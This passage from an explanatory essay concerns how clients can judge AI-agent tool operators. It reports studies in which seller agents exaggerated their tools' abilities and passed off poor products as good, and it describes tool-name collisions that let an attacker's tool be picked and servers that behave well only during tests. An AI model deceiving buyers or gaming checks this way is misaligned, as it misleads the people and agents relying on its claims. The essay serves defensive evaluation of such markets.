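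However, a capable model can't recover information that sellers leave out. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten real tools for looking up Amazon data, running each on 360 questions to measure what it could do. Four answered none of them. An AI agent then wrote each tool's description with the sole aim of getting buyers to choose the tool more often. The buyers were two commercial coding agents, running Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and they saw only the descriptions.

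With the original descriptions, 89% of the buyers' picks were tools that could answer the question. The sellers ran on five different models, and with all five they began to promise data that their tools mostly didn't return. With four of the models, the exaggeration was mild and buyers did about as well as before. With the fifth, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers copied one another's claims until the descriptions looked alike. Buyers then mostly took whichever tool came first in the list, and their success rate fell to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from choosing at random.

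This is Akerlof's market for lemons with agents as both buyers and sellers. Tang and colleagues hid vendors' names and usage counts from the buyers, so a real marketplace might work better. The Gemini sellers exaggerated only mildly when their instructions included one added sentence telling them to claim only what their tools returned. However, a buyer can't tell whether a seller's instructions include that sentence.

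Making false claims expensive is a more dependable remedy. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which sellers could back a claim with a deposit. An honest seller of a good product made $4 on a sale, and a seller who passed off a poor product as a good one made $6. The deposit was $8, and a deceived buyer could claim it for a fee of $1. With the deposit, cheating earned less than honesty on average if buyers challenged more than a quarter of the fakes (6 − 8p < 4 when p > ¼, where p is the share challenged). Sales of fakes fell from about 46 per run to 14. But the deposit made little difference to cheating under simulated pressure from a price war.

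Buyers in that market learned the true quality after each purchase, but a salon may never learn how carelessly an operator guarded its customer list. A deposit can therefore back a promise that anyone can check, such as "we answer security reports within three working days", but not a vague one such as "we take security seriously".

An agent that has chosen a trustworthy operator may still call someone else's tool. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol requires tool names to be unique only within one server. If the furniture shop's agent connects to two servers that both offer a tool called "send_invoice", the protocol does not require it to tell them apart by provider. Among the five clients in the paper, the possible results included choosing an attacker's tool, asking the user, and choosing inconsistently.

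### What a registry could check

A registry could check these services once for all of these clients. The MCP registry already ties each server's name to a domain or a GitHub account, but a criminal can own a domain. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites research that found 47 servers on public registries that stole passwords, ran attackers' code or secretly altered results.

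The table lists further checks, and how an operator could pass each one without being careful.

| What the registry could check | How a careless operator could still pass |
|---|---|
| Is there a valid security.txt file? | Copy one and renew it once a year |
| Does someone answer an unannounced question within three days? | Let an AI agent answer, unless the registry also calls the phone number |
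| Does the tool return what its description promises? | Behave well only during tests |
| Have the tools or their descriptions changed since the last check? | Ask for wide permissions at the start |
| How long did past vulnerabilities stay open after a report? | Publish nothing, so a blank should read "unknown", not "none" |

Tang and colleagues recommend the third check, because a platform that runs the tools can see what they return. The second is the easiest way to find out whether anyone is on duty. The registry should show its own findings separately from the operator's claims, in fields that a program can read. Whoever runs the client agent can then set a fixed rule in ordinary code, such as never sending customer records to a service that failed its last contact test. Because the model doesn't apply the rule, nothing in a seller's description can make the agent break it.

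If operators pay for a registry's checks, the registry loses a fee whenever it rejects an operator. TRUSTe was in this position. Publishing failures and removals would at least let outsiders see whether any operator ever fails.

A company with a handful of suppliers can do the same for itself. Under the scheme in *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), its software checks that a signed statement about a server comes from an issuer the company chose in advance, allows only the tools on a fixed list, and records each decision. The statement is only as reliable as the issuer's checks. *MCPShield* (2026) proposes trying out an unfamiliar server's tools before relying on them, and reports good protection against six kinds of attack. An attacker could still wait until after the trial to misuse the tools.

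### Objections

A minority of clients can be enough to make an operator careful, although few will do any of this and the Chrome experiment supports the concern that operators may see no reward for care. The booking firm runs one service for all forty salons, so if a chain that owns eight of them insists on a working security contact, the other thirty-two get it too. Other clients don't benefit when a large customer negotiates protections for itself alone, as banks and hospitals often do. Small clients then depend on registries, insurers and journalists to check operators for them.

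Published advisories can also make an honest operator look worse than a secretive one, but how a client should interpret them depends on which operators publish. Suppose that 60% of careful operators have published at least one advisory in the past two years, compared with 20% of careless ones, who may have had more vulnerabilities but kept quiet. A client who was 50% confident that an operator was careful should then be 75% confident after finding an advisory. If a law made every operator publish, a long list would more often mean a badly built service, and the same advisory could count against the operator. For now, publication is mostly voluntary, so having an advisory is usually a better sign than having none. Clients can also read the advisories to see how long each fix took, whether the operator told customers directly, and whether the same mistake keeps recurring.

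Clients may simply choose a company they know, and they have some reason to. A large company usually has security staff and a reputation to lose, and among AI vendors the model developers are the most likely to have a reporting channel. But a company's size is a poor guide to whether it will tell clients about a problem. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and AWS didn't write to Amazon Quick's customers at all.

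A client can start with more trust in a well-known operator and still apply the same tests to every operator. Suppose a client starts with 70% confidence in a well-known operator and 30% in an unknown one, and both publish a policy. By the table's figures, confidence in the well-known operator falls to 40% if it ignores the owner's question, while confidence in the unknown one rises to 72% if it answers. A three-person firm can answer an email more easily than it can pay for an outside audit, so a client that demands an audit from every supplier will end up with large operators anyway.

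### Checks for a client

The salon owner could make these checks in order, and stop as soon as the remaining risk is small enough to accept.

1. List what the agent will be able to read, send and spend, and remove whatever it doesn't need. If nothing valuable is left, the rest is optional.
2. Confirm who the operator is, using the company number and domain on its contract or invoice.
3. Find the security contact and the disclosure policy. Look for details that a copied template would get wrong, such as the agent's actual tools or a deadline that the firm could miss.
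4. Ask the security contact who can switch the agent off at the weekend, and call the number. Allow three working days for the reply.
5. Ask for past advisories and incidents. Read the most recent one for its dates and for how customers heard about it.
6. Ask what an outsider has tested, and whether the test covered the whole agent or only the model.
7. Put the important promises in the contract, above all how soon the operator will tell the salon about a leak, and through whom.
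8. Start with one salon or a month of bookings, and widen the agent's access if all goes well.

The first four take the owner perhaps half an hour and may be enough for a single salon. The fourth is worth repeating every year because the person who answered may have left.
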